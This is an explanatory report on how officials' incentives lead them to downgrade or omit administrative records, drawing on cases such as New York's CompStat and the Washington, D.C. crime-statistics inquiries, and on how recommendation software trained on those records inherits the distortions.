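# Gaming and Omission in Institutional Data: How Officials' Incentives Can Corrupt the Records That Recommendation Systems Learn From

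## What institutional records are and how recommenders learn from them

Administrative data are the records that an institution makes while doing its own work, such as crime reports, court judgments, diagnoses, waiting lists and payrolls. A police force records an assault so that an officer will investigate it, and a hospital records a referral so that the patient gets an appointment. Public bodies now also buy or build software that looks for patterns in old records and suggests what an official should do about a new case. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) lists such systems in criminal justice, tax audits, fraud detection, child protection and job centres. These systems are recommenders. They give an official a score, a ranking or a list of similar cases, and the official usually makes the final decision.

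A record-keeper is the official or unit that decides whether and how an event is recorded. Record-keepers often have a stake in what the records show. For example, a police commander who answers to a mayor for the number of robberies also supervises the officers who decide what counts as a robbery. If an officer records a robbery as a lost phone, the commander's figures improve. Software that later learns from these records treats the street where the robbery happened as safer than it was, and may send patrols elsewhere.

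### One event, from the street to the recommendation

England and Wales set out their crime recording rules in unusual detail, so an assault there is a useful example. Someone punches a man outside a pub. Whether the assault is recorded depends at first on people with no official role. According to *Crime recording process*, a guide from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, the police may learn of a crime when a victim or witness phones, goes online or speaks to an officer, when another agency refers it, or when they come across it themselves. If the man tells nobody and the police don't learn of the assault in another way, it isn't recorded.

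When a passer-by phones the police to say that someone has collapsed, the call handler opens an incident log and gives it a code for the type of incident. In a similar example from HMICFRS, the log opens as "Public Safety and Welfare". The police then learn that there was an assault, so they close the log as "Crime–Violent" and open a separate crime record. The call handler can choose the wrong opening code, but the decision at closing matters more because it determines whether a crime is recorded.

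The test for that decision favours the victim. Under the Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025), police must record a crime if, on the balance of probability, the victim's account describes one and no credible evidence to the contrary is immediately available. They have 24 hours from the report, with rare exceptions, and may not wait for an investigation. They must record the crime even if the victim confirms the attack but doesn't want a prosecution. If the police suspect a crime but cannot find a victim, however, the event normally stays a "crime related incident". Officers must make reasonable enquiries, but one who makes feeble enquiries can close the log on the man from the pavement without recording a crime or writing anything false.

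The officer then chooses a category. Assault without injury carries a maximum of six months in prison, and actual bodily harm carries a maximum of five years. If the attacker also took the man's phone, the offence may be robbery, which carries a maximum of life, or theft from the person, which carries a maximum of seven years. When one attack contains several offences against the same victim, the officer generally counts only the most serious, so a mistake or a lie about that offence changes the whole entry. Downgrading means recording an event under a less serious category, often one that the published figures leave out.

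Others can still change the entry. Supervisors use the closing codes to check officers' work, and they can query a code or press an officer to change it. Each force also has a crime registrar who oversees recording. The registrar, or another decision-maker with the authority, may reclassify a crime when new information arrives or the first category proves wrong, and must record the reason. To cancel a crime because it never happened, the police need verifiable information that it didn't. HMICFRS gives the example of a reported rape, whose record must stay open if investigators remain unsure what happened. The registrar must be outside operational line command, which makes sense only if those in the line of command might prefer a different decision. However, the registrar still answers to a chief officer.

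The force sends its counts to the Home Secretary, who can demand them by law, and the record joins a dataset. Analysts can then change it by deciding which categories to keep, which entries to treat as duplicates and which other agencies' files to link. An analyst who builds a table of violent crimes and discards the incident logs may throw away the only trace of an assault that an officer closed as a collapse. The datasets are also growing. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for a huge increase in data sharing between forces, and AI tools being developed with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. A doubtful entry from one force could then reach software used by many others.

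A developer trains a model on the dataset and can change what the record means by choosing which outcome to predict. The model produces a recommendation, which an official can follow or override. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare hotline where less experienced staff relied on the risk score more than senior staff did. The official's action then creates new records. If the force sends more officers to the pub's street, they will record more assaults there whether or not more happen. This is a simple case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it will later learn from.

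### Features, labels, training and the held-out test

Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, point out that the word "algorithm" has two meanings in this field. It can refer to the training algorithm, which is a procedure for finding a pattern in data, or to the learned model it produces, which is a rule that takes in facts about a new case and returns a prediction.

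A police force that wants to predict where violence will break out next week might divide the city into squares and build a dataset in which each row describes one square in one week. The features are facts available beforehand, such as how many violent crimes officers recorded in the square last month, how many pubs it has, and whether a football match is due. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which is 1 if officers recorded a violent crime in the square that week and 0 if they did not. Row i has features Xᵢ and a label Yᵢ, and training means choosing a function f that brings f(Xᵢ) as close as possible to Yᵢ across all the rows. A common method starts with arbitrary weights on the features, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times.

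A model could predict its training labels by memorising the rows, so developers hold some rows back, train on the rest, and count how often the model predicts the held-out labels correctly. Success on this test means that the pattern carries over to rows the model never saw. But the held-out labels come from the same officers as the training labels. If an officer filed the punch outside the pub as a collapse, and nothing else happened in that square, the row holds a 0, and a model that predicts 0 is counted as correct. The test measures agreement with the record, so it shows how well the model predicts what happened on the street only as far as the record is true.

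Even when officials record a label honestly, it often stands in for something harder to observe. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues distinguish the true outcome from the measured proxy, citing an algorithm that used the cost of patients' health care as a proxy for their health needs. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm underestimated their risk. Collecting more data does not fix this, because every new row has the same gap between cost and need. In crime data, last month's labels also become this month's features, so one altered entry can distort the model's predictions twice, first as a label and then as a feature.

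### Scores, rankings and similar cases

A risk score is a number assigned to a person or household. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a much-studied one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Maltreatment is hard to measure directly, so the county used two other outcomes, as Levy and colleagues recount: whether someone reported the child again, and whether the child went into foster care. Neighbours and teachers make the reports, but the agency and the courts decide on foster care, so the score partly predicted the agency's own decisions.

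Rankings are useful to agencies that cannot check everything. The software orders streets, firms or payslips by predicted risk, and staff work down the list until they run out of time. British police are already trying out or using AI to predict crime hotspots and allocate resources, according to *Policing and AI*, a page from the UK research network SPRITE+. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*, a November 2026 report by Ali, describes a mapping system that directs patrols in Dubai. Audit offices work in a similar way. *Creating Data Infrastructures for Government Analytics*, a World Bank handbook chapter by Farooq and Kim, describes a machine-learning system that detects fraud for the auditors of Brazil's federal payroll and has cut their costs.

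Software that retrieves similar cases compares the text of a new case with the text of old ones and returns the closest matches for a judge or caseworker to read, without producing a forecast. Since 2020, China's Supreme People's Court has told judges to search for similar past judgments before they decide several kinds of case. Retrieval can work without labels, but it cannot return a judgment that a court never uploaded, so a court can distort the results without falsifying an outcome.

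### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, gave a paper on monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Governments had begun to set money supply targets based on relationships that had held in past data. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* notes that he called the line a throwaway remark. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the saying from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin in 1996 to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997.

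Goodhart's law is not a law in the strict sense. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways that relying on a metric can go wrong, some of which require no dishonesty. For example, anyone who picks the top scorers on a noisy test also picks people who were lucky. Earlier mathematical work reviewed in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* found that the law holds in some cases and fails in others, depending on how common extreme values are in the goal and in the gap between the goal and the measure.

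The American social psychologist Donald Campbell was studying how to evaluate social programmes in the 1970s. His law holds that the more weight an indicator carries in public decisions, the harder people will push to corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to track. He used police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, as an example of both effects. Officers under pressure over a low rate could leave complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found burglars who received lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he believed they had not committed. These deals made the clearance rate inaccurate and the sentencing unjust.

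Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his comparisons came from Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count despite its many safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Votes decided jobs and money, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Campbell's law is the more useful of the two laws for recommenders, because a recommender is one more use of the record. Officials who had no reason to falsify a figure while it sat in an archive may have one once the figure decides where inspectors go.

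### Four ways for a record to be wrong

Honest error is common, so a gap between the record and the event does not show that anyone cheated. The Home Office's *Police recorded crime* data, updated in July 2026, cover crimes that forces later transferred or cancelled, some because an officer had recorded them by mistake. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime Recording Standard* for 2026–27 lets police reclassify a crime as "No Crime" when credible new information shows that none took place. Farooq and Kim warn that mistakes may be widespread even in governments' files on their own staff. A dishonest cancellation can carry the same code as an honest one, so a single entry seldom shows whether someone cheated. A long run of changes that favour the record-keeper is better evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect that pattern from honest mistakes.

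Victims who do not report crimes leave another kind of gap. The man outside the pub may distrust the police or fear his attacker, so officials never receive a report that they could omit. Records can also leave out people who never needed the institution. Levy and colleagues note that Allegheny County drew on data from welfare offices, public health insurance and the county jail, but had no such data on families who could pay for private services.

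Citizens may also game a rule, in which case they deceive the official with a false record. Someone who learns which features a model rewards can change one without changing the outcome the model predicts. Researchers call the study of such behaviour strategic classification. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues observe that agencies must keep updating their fraud-detection systems because the people under scrutiny adapt to them.

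The remaining possibility, which the rest of this report covers, is that officials alter the record themselves. They may downgrade an event, or they may leave it out because recording it would harm them or their superiors, which is called strategic omission. Records omitted this way are missing not at random, meaning that whether an entry is absent depends on what it would have contained. Levy and colleagues retell an early case from New York City, where analysts built a model to decide which fire stations to close. Deaths and injuries were too rare, and depended on too much besides the fire service, to serve as a measure of success, so the analysts chose response time and gave lieutenants stopwatches to record it. The times therefore came from staff whose own stations were at risk, and firefighters who opposed the project fudged them.

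## Why officials alter or omit records

The New York firefighters who fudged their response times wanted to keep their stations open. Other officials have altered records to save their careers, to hide what they or their colleagues had done, or to bring in money. Some officials lower the figures and others raise them. A police commander usually wants to record fewer serious crimes, while a head teacher whose budget depends on enrolment wants to record more pupils.

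Altering a record often takes little effort, because the rules leave so much to judgement. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens (1974) explained how American police could lower the Crime Index, the FBI's count of seven serious offences. The index then covered thefts of $50 or more, so an officer could keep a theft out of it by valuing the stolen goods at $49. To keep a burglary out, the officer had to record it as a theft by ignoring the break-in, and then undervalue the goods. Robbery was harder to downgrade, because the victim had been there and might care how the police recorded it. Even so, Seidman and Couzens cite a newspaper story about a 61-year-old man who said a robber had repeatedly hit him in the face. The man was wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him, but the officer wrote that he was uninjured and called the crime a simple larceny.

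### Careers and CompStat

In 1994 William Bratton, then New York's police commissioner, introduced CompStat, which combined computer maps of recent crime with numerical targets for reducing it. Senior managers reviewed the latest figures at regular meetings and credited or blamed commanders, as Allinson (2012) describes in a review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, a book critical of the system. Recorded crime in New York fell substantially over the following years, and other forces copied CompStat.

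*NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010) examined whether pressure from CompStat meetings led to inaccurate figures. Eterno had retired from the NYPD as a captain, and Silverman had earlier written a broadly favourable book about its reforms. In 2008 they surveyed 491 retired commanders, 309 of whom had served under CompStat.

About half of those 309 knew of changes to crime reports. Some changes are honest corrections, so the survey also asked whether they were ethical. The Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, which defends the police, reports that 22.5% of the 160 people who answered thought the changes were ethical and 53.8% thought they were highly unethical. According to Allinson, 78% considered at least some of them unethical. That is about 124 people, or 40% of the commanders from the CompStat years. Each of them might have had one report in mind or hundreds, so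 the survey can't show how many crimes disappeared from the figures.

In a larger survey in 2012, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, 2014) emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks and received 1,962 replies, of which they analysed 1,770. They asked whether officers had personal knowledge of reports changed to make the figures look better, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how much pressure managers had put on precinct staff.

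| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of altered reports | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

One respondent had seen a clear robbery recorded as a separate theft and assault, both misdemeanours. Another had seen thefts recorded as "lost property". A third wrote that commanders "lived in mortal fear of being embarrassed or removed from command".

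CompStat alone doesn't explain the pattern in the table. The share of officers who knew of altered reports barely rose in the system's first years, then jumped among those who retired after 2001. Eterno and colleagues suggest that once crime had fallen so far, further cuts became harder and commanders turned to gaming the numbers. The survey's design may also explain part of the jump. Officers who had retired since 1994 were asked to consider only events from that year on, so one who left in 1996 had about two years to draw on and one who left in 2010 had about sixteen. Officers who retired before CompStat could draw on their whole careers, but their memories were older. Nearly a third of them also knew of altered reports, so the practice is older than CompStat.

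Pressure from managers predicted the officers' answers, while rank, race, sex and education made no detectable difference. Each extra point of pressure to downgrade went with 36% higher odds of knowing about altered reports, and each extra point of pressure to be accurate went with 12% lower odds. However, the same people supplied the pressure scores and the accounts of manipulation, so a retiree with a grudge could have exaggerated both.

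Figures from outside the police are mixed. Emergency-room visits for assault in New York rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported that assaults fell by nearly half. The criminologist Franklin Zimring replied to Eterno and Silverman that police figures for murder, robbery, burglary and car theft matched insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys well. He accepted that some downgrading happened in every force he knew of, but thought it was too small to discredit New York's figures. Eterno and Silverman answered that the police had discouraged car owners from filing claims by questioning them at length and sending them back to the scene.

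Both sides could be largely right, because Zimring's comparison did not include assault. An owner who wants an insurance payment for a stolen car has a reason to insist that police record the theft. But whether an assault is recorded as serious or minor depends much more on the officer.

### Why close monitoring can reward falsification

An officer who spends a month on an unsuccessful investigation has as little to show for it as one who did no work. Eckhouse (2020) based a model on this problem in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*. She uses "metrics management" to mean systems like CompStat, in which supervisors use figures to monitor staff and hold them to account.

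In the model, a supervisor first chooses m, the probability of checking on an officer. The officer then shirks, takes on a long-term project that succeeds with probability p, or does "guaranteed work", such as making a minor drug arrest, which always produces a result. If the supervisor checks and finds nothing to show, the officer pays a penalty z. If S, L and G are what the three choices are worth to the officer without any checks, then with checks they are worth:

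- shirking: S − mz
- long-term project: L − (1 − p)mz
- guaranteed work: G

Eckhouse treats falsifying data as another kind of work with guaranteed results. It reliably improves the figures in time for the next meeting, while any scandal usually comes much later.

Suppose shirking is worth 5 to the officer (S), the long-term project 4 (L) and guaranteed work 2 (G), with a penalty of 10 and an even chance that the project succeeds. Without checks, the officer shirks. If the supervisor checks 30% of the time, shirking is worth 2 and the project 2.5, so the officer investigates. If the supervisor checks half the time, the project is worth 1.5, less than guaranteed work, so the officer switches to guaranteed work. The switch happens once the supervisor checks more than 40% of the time, even though this officer prefers investigations to routine arrests. A harsher penalty has the same effect as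 more frequent checks, because only the product of the checking rate and the penalty, mz, matters.

Testing this is difficult, since a downgraded assault looks just like a minor one in the data. Eckhouse found a type of manipulation that leaves a trace. American police can mark a crime report as "unfounded" if they conclude that the crime did not happen, and the FBI collects those decisions. The common but mistaken belief that rape reports are especially likely to be false gives police an excuse to use the label for rapes that they don't have for other crimes. If CompStat encouraged falsification, the share of reports marked unfounded should therefore rise for rapes alone, whereas if it only improved record-keeping, the share should also change for car thefts and murders.

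Eckhouse compared 47 police departments in large American cities before and after they adopted CompStat or a similar system, using data from 1990 to 2013. She allowed for lasting differences between cities and for national changes from year to year. After adoption, the share of rapes marked unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, a 28% increase relative to the average of 6.8%. The changes in the unfounded shares for car theft and murder were smaller than one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

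Police also made at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year, as the model predicts. With New York included, the figure was over 20,000. Serious crime did not fall. Police counted a larger share of serious crimes as solved, but for rape, more than half of the improvement came from the extra unfounded cases.

The rape result is good evidence of falsification in many cities. It probably understates the total, because it covers only one method of falsification and one offence. The finding on serious crime is harder to interpret. Eckhouse took those figures from police records too, and widespread downgrading should have made recorded crime fall even if real crime had not changed. The downgrading may have been too small to show up in the totals, or a rise in real crime may have hidden it. Her estimate is too imprecise to resolve this, because its margin of error is more than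 6,000 serious incidents per city per year in either direction.

Even a few altered records can do serious damage. Eckhouse recounts that in 2002 New York police recorded a series of related sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other misdemeanours. Over two months the attacker grew bolder. A detective found the pattern by going back through the precinct's complaints, but only after the police had caught the attacker and he had confessed. Software that looked for links between recorded sex crimes would also have missed the pattern.

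### Hiding what officials have done

A commander with a bad robbery figure risks a humiliating meeting, but officials have a stronger reason to omit records of their own misconduct, because those records can lead to prosecution. Police in the United States kill about three people a day, and fewer than half of these deaths appear as police killings in official statistics. In nearly 150 counties, the sheriff is also the coroner, who certifies how people died. When a deputy there kills someone, the deputy's boss decides whether to call the death a homicide.

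Poblete-Cazenave (2026), in *Policing Police Violence*, matched more than 24,000 police killings between 2000 and 2024 to FBI records. Among killings that happened close together on either side of a county border, those on the sheriff-coroner side were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to be reported to the FBI. The overall reporting rate was higher in sheriff-coroner counties (45%) than in counties where the police had no say in certifying deaths (35%). But the two groups of counties differ in many other ways, which is why Poblete-Cazenave compared killings near borders.

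The killings were missing from the reports that police were expected, but not required, to send to the FBI. The sheriffs do not seem to have falsified the death certificates, because national mortality data, which come from those certificates, showed no similar gap at the borders. The gap in FBI reports was largest for killings of fleeing suspects, where an officer's account is harder to check. It also grew after the protests over the deaths of Michael Brown in 2014 and George Floyd in 2020, which suggests that public attention gave sheriffs more to fear from an honest report.

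Nine counties merged the two offices during the period, which provides a further but weaker test. There was no clear gap at their borders before the mergers, and there was a large one afterwards. However, most of the killings in this test came from a single Californian county, San Bernardino, and the estimated change falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

### When money follows the numbers

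When a budget depends on a count, officials have a reason to inflate it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has pointed out that schools that report more pupils get more teachers and funding. Parents who answer a household survey gain nothing by inventing a child, so their answers can be compared with the schools' counts.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official figures with surveys across Africa. An earlier version, published by the Center for Global Development, drew on 46 surveys in 21 countries. School enrolment grew by about a third more in the official figures than in the surveys, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. The researchers found no such bias outside Africa. In Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, the gap opened when the government stopped relying on school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil.

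Sandefur and Glassman distinguish governments that mislead others from governments that are themselves misled. Governments overstated vaccination rates to foreign donors under an aid programme that paid for higher reported rates, while schools gave inflated numbers to their own ministries. Rich countries have similar problems. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers have a reason to record extra diagnoses.

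The same official can also face pressure to lower one number and raise another. Under CompStat, a precinct looked good if it had few robberies and many arrests. A developer correcting such data can't assume that the true number is always higher than the recorded one, and may need to adjust robberies up and arrests down.

### When silence looks like bad news

An omission helps an official only if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sensible buyers aren't misled when sellers withhold what they know about the quality of their goods. The argument applies just as well to officials and the people who read their records.

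Suppose every police district has an inspection score between 0 and 1, where higher is better and all scores are equally likely. A commander can publish the score or withhold it, but can't forge it, and readers know that every district has one. If all the commanders with scores below 0.5 withheld them, readers would assume that the withheld scores averaged 0.25. A commander with a score of 0.4 would then do better by publishing. Once everyone above 0.25 had published, readers would lower their estimate for the remaining districts to 0.125, and more commanders would have a reason to publish. This would continue until only a commander with a score of 0 had nothing to lose by withholding it.

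Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, described an exception in 1985. The argument fails if there are innocent reasons why some records don't exist. If inspectors visited only some districts and readers don't know which, a commander with a bad score can withhold it and pass for one who never had an inspection.

Let q be the share of districts that have a score, and t the score below which commanders keep quiet. Silent districts are a mixture. A share 1 − q of all districts have no score, and their true quality averages 0.5. A further share qt are hiding scores that average t/2. A commander whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing it and being taken for an average silent district, so

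t = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

which gives

t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

If half the districts have scores, commanders withhold those below about 0.414, and about 29% of the districts that report no score are hiding one. If 80% have scores, commanders withhold those below about 0.309, and the share hiding a score rises to about 55%. A missing score therefore becomes more suspicious as records become more complete. But omission declines slowly. Even if 99% of districts had scores, commanders would still withhold those below about 0.09.

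The missing police killings fit Dye's exception. Poblete-Cazenave found that 58% of these killings were absent from the FBI's records even in counties where the police have no role in certifying deaths. When so many are missing, people have little reason to suspect a sheriff who omits another.

Both arguments also depend on a reader who suspects that missing records hide bad news, but software often makes no such inference. A model trained on the city squares described earlier rates a square with no recorded crime as the safest possible. Commanders who want their districts to look safe then have a reason to omit every violent crime they can, including those they would have disclosed to a more sceptical reader.

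### When nobody can check the figure

Officials can misstate facts as well as hide records. An officer can write that a stolen bicycle was worth $49, and if nobody else knows its value, no accurate record exists. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of misstatement. In its model, someone with private data sends a report to a learner, meaning whoever trains the software. The report takes no effort or money to make, and the learner can't verify it. The approach builds on a theory of communication that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982.

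In the simplest version, the private data point to a single best value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The learner wants to estimate this value correctly, but the sender wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount b, the bias, which both sides know. If the learner believed exact reports, a sender with a true value of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The learner would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the sender would add more, and soon the learner would get no information from exact reports.

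Vague reports can survive. Suppose the sender only ever reports "low" or "high", with the split at t. On hearing "low", the learner estimates the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "high", it estimates (1 + t)/2. A sender whose true value is exactly t must be indifferent between the two, so the estimate that this sender would like, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = ½ − 2b.

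The split is above 0 only if b is below ¼. With a larger bias, every sender would prefer to say "high", and the learner would do best to ignore the report. At b = 0.1, the split falls at 0.3, the learner's two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65, and a third message is not possible. At b = 0.01, seven messages would be possible. Even then, communication may fail altogether, because if the learner ignores all reports, the sender has no reason to make them informative.

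Aryal and colleagues do not discuss public officials, so applying their result to a police commander goes beyond their paper. A commander wants a lower crime figure, so the bias runs in the opposite direction from the example. With a bias of the same size, 0.1, the split moves to 0.7, and the learner estimates 0.35 for every district below that point. Commanders of districts with true levels of 0.1 and 0.65 would then send the same message, and software that ranked districts for extra patrols could not distinguish between the two.

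A learner can't recover what the commander has hidden just by expecting the figures to be biased. If the learner took all figures at face value, commanders would take 0.1 off most of them, and the learner would be wrong by about that much each time. A learner who expects the bias gets the average right, but its typical error is about 0.18, because it now has only two messages to learn from. Reducing the commander's bias or finding a figure that someone else can check would be better.

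The model leaves out the risk that real officials run when they lie. By 2012, at least eleven New York officers had been convicted of manipulating crime figures, according to Eterno and Silverman's count in Allinson's review. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026), accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, shows that raising the penalties for manipulation or making reports harder to change can increase misreporting. In the paper's model, an offender decides whether to commit a crime, and an enforcer decides how hard to work and what to report. The enforcer may misreport because the report affects what others believe about the enforcer.

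Their model can also have several equilibria, or stable combinations of behaviour, so two police forces with the same rules and incentives might settle into different reporting habits. A force may under-report or over-report crime. Because the result is theoretical, it shows that tougher penalties can make records worse, but not how often this happens.

Gibilisco and Horz warn that a policy's effect on reported crime will differ from its effect on true crime, and may be larger or smaller. If a city doubled the penalty for downgrading and recorded crime then rose, officers might have become more honest, crime might have increased, or officers might have begun to over-report it. No one could tell which from the police figures alone.

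## The dispute over police crime records in Washington, D.C.

In August 2025 President Donald Trump took temporary control of the police in Washington, D.C., and sent in the National Guard, saying violent crime was rising. But a police dashboard showed violent crime down 27% from the year before, according to Axios' *Trump allegation that D.C. faked crime data spurs Justice Department probe* (2025). Trump called the numbers fake. In May the Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) had put a district commander, Michael Pulliam, on paid leave over an allegation that he had changed his district's crime data. Pulliam denied it, according to Axios' *D.C. police in turmoil after allegations of crime stats being cooked* (2026).

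Over the following year, federal prosecutors, a House of Representatives committee, the department's internal affairs division and the city's Inspector General investigated. They gathered detailed evidence that officials had moved crimes into less serious categories, but they did not establish how much this lowered the totals. Neither the House committee nor the prosecutors found grounds to charge anyone with a crime, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

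### Nine offences and everything else

An officer in Washington writes up an incident in a records system called Mark43, and a sergeant or lieutenant checks the report and its category. Approved reports then feed a public website and a daily crime report. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) explains that the public figures cover nine offences and count only the most serious offence in each incident. The nine include homicide, robbery, burglary, theft and assault with a dangerous weapon. If an officer records an event as anything else, it stays in Mark43 but is left out of the public count, so the choice of category can lower the count without anyone deleting a report or inventing a fact.

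The police also send data to the FBI, whose count includes dozens more types of offence and records up to ten offences per incident. The two counts can differ without any manipulation. For 2025, the city's count showed 126 homicides and the FBI's showed 116, and the Inspector General considered both correct under their own rules. Definitions can also differ. An attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault under D.C. law but an aggravated assault under the FBI's definitions.

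### How a crime could drop out of the count

*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, gives the fullest account of how the crime records were allegedly manipulated. The committee's Republican staff interviewed eight commanders, seven then running police districts and one suspended, and published excerpts without their names. The commanders said a new step was added under Pamela Smith, who led the department for about two years and announced her resignation in December 2025. They had to report any crime that would affect the public figures to their superiors, who told Smith, before anyone classified it in Mark43. They testified that senior staff seldom got involved in classification under earlier chiefs. If senior staff settle the category before an officer enters it, the system has no earlier version for an auditor to compare.

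Commander A gave the example of a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander briefed a superior on it as an assault with a dangerous weapon. The superior phoned an executive assistant chief, then called back to say that it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. The commander asked whether this was a question or an order and learned that the executive assistant chief had decided on endangerment, so the shooting was classified that way. Endangerment with a firearm, a fairly new offence in D.C. law, covers recklessly firing a gun and is not one of the nine.

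Other commanders defended the new category. Commander D thought police would previously have recorded most of these cases as unlawful discharge of a gun, a lesser offence, so the new law led them to record a more serious offence. Commander A and Commander D could both be right about different shootings. Someone who fires into the air and someone who shoots at a person and misses may leave the same shell casings, so officers at the scene may not know which happened. In such cases, a superior can choose the category that looks better.

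Burglaries were allegedly split into their component offenses. When Commander B first took over a district, the commander noticed calls that came in as burglaries and ended up as "unlawful entry" and "theft". In one type of report, a resident came home to find the door open and the television gone from the wall. The commander said that unlawful entry and theft were technically accurate but that burglary was the proper charge. The public figures include theft but not unlawful entry, so part of the event could still appear there unless someone also downgraded the theft.

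Downgrading a theft meant recording it as "taking property without right", which is also outside the nine. This is the best-documented of the alleged methods, and it predates Smith's time as chief. *A DC Police Sergeant Exposed Her Superiors for Misclassifying Crimes*, published by the conservative Washington Free Beacon, draws on exhibits from a lawsuit that Sergeant Charlotte Djossou brought in 2020. In a deposition, a former commander of the Fourth District confirmed that in 2018 he had asked a captain to address thefts that were pushing up the district's statistics. The captain and a lieutenant proposed the lesser category, and the lieutenant acknowledged that they chose it because the public crime report did not track it. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers to ask them to reclassify minor thefts. Use of the category grew by 500% after the directives, according to an internal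 investigation included in the lawsuit.

Djossou also described a woman with a deep cut from her forehead to her chin. The responding officer called it in as an assault with a dangerous weapon, but a captain allegedly recorded it as "Sick person to the hospital". The city settled the case, and a judge dismissed it in August 2025, so no court ruled on her allegations. The email and the deposition are still stronger evidence of deliberate downgrading than a jump in the numbers would be, because they show what officials asked for and why.

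### What the investigators found

The inquiries drew on different evidence, which explains some of their disagreements.

| Inquiry | Evidence | Main finding | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority staff, December 2025 | Interviews with eight commanders | Smith pressured commanders to lower classifications | No count of altered reports |
| House Democratic staff, December 2025 | The same eight interviews, plus public data | Reclassification is routine and crime fell | No review of individual reports |
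| US Attorney's office, December 2025 | Nearly 6,000 reports and more than 50 witnesses | Officials misclassified a "significant number" of reports | Detailed counts come from a leaked draft |
| Police internal affairs, spring 2026 | Interviews and officials' changes to reports | 19 officers linked to misconduct, 13 facing dismissal | The department has not released the file |
| Inspector General, July 2026 | 30 interviews, patrol ride-alongs, policies and a sample of reports | A "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls | Did not test whether past figures were accurate |

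The two House reports rely on the same witnesses. In the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), Commander A, who had objected to the endangerment classification, explains that categories often change as police find video or new witnesses, and that this is not necessarily cause for alarm. Commander D reported no pressure to downgrade crimes but said commanders feared being transferred if their numbers rose. Four commanders considered the daily report broadly accurate. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats published their reply, so readers had only the excerpts each party chose.

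The commanders' accounts of Smith's crime briefings are more consistent. She held briefings five times a week, twice in person and three times by video. Earlier chiefs had met commanders weekly, in a format that dated from the 1990s and the spread of CompStat. Commander E recalled having to explain roughly 13 robberies in a day and feeling like the robber. Commander B said that when one official couldn't answer a question about a school fight, Smith said she would rather he made something up, and that the department transferred him the next day. Smith has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. In her farewell speech, she said she would never compromise her integrity "for a few crime numbers" (The Washington Times, 2026).

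The US Attorney's office, under Jeanine Pirro, checked far more paperwork. Pirro, a Trump ally, announced in December 2025 that the misclassified reports made crime look "artificially lower than it was" but that the conduct was not criminal, according to Fox News. The Washington Informer quoted a draft of her office's report as calling the data "likely unreliable and inaccurate due to misclassifications". FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, citing a *Washington Post* story, says the draft also described years of downgrading before Smith became chief and a significant increase in pressure under her.

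The draft gave little support to the House majority's most striking example. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff, the prosecutors found only six reports misclassified as endangerment with a firearm, and none of the six should have been an assault with a dangerous weapon. They did find ten aggravated assaults that belonged in that category. These counts suggest that downgrading assaults to endangerment with a firearm was rare or hard to prove. A reviewer who works from written reports sees only what the officer chose to write, so if the officer left out that the gunman was aiming at someone, endangerment would look like the right category.

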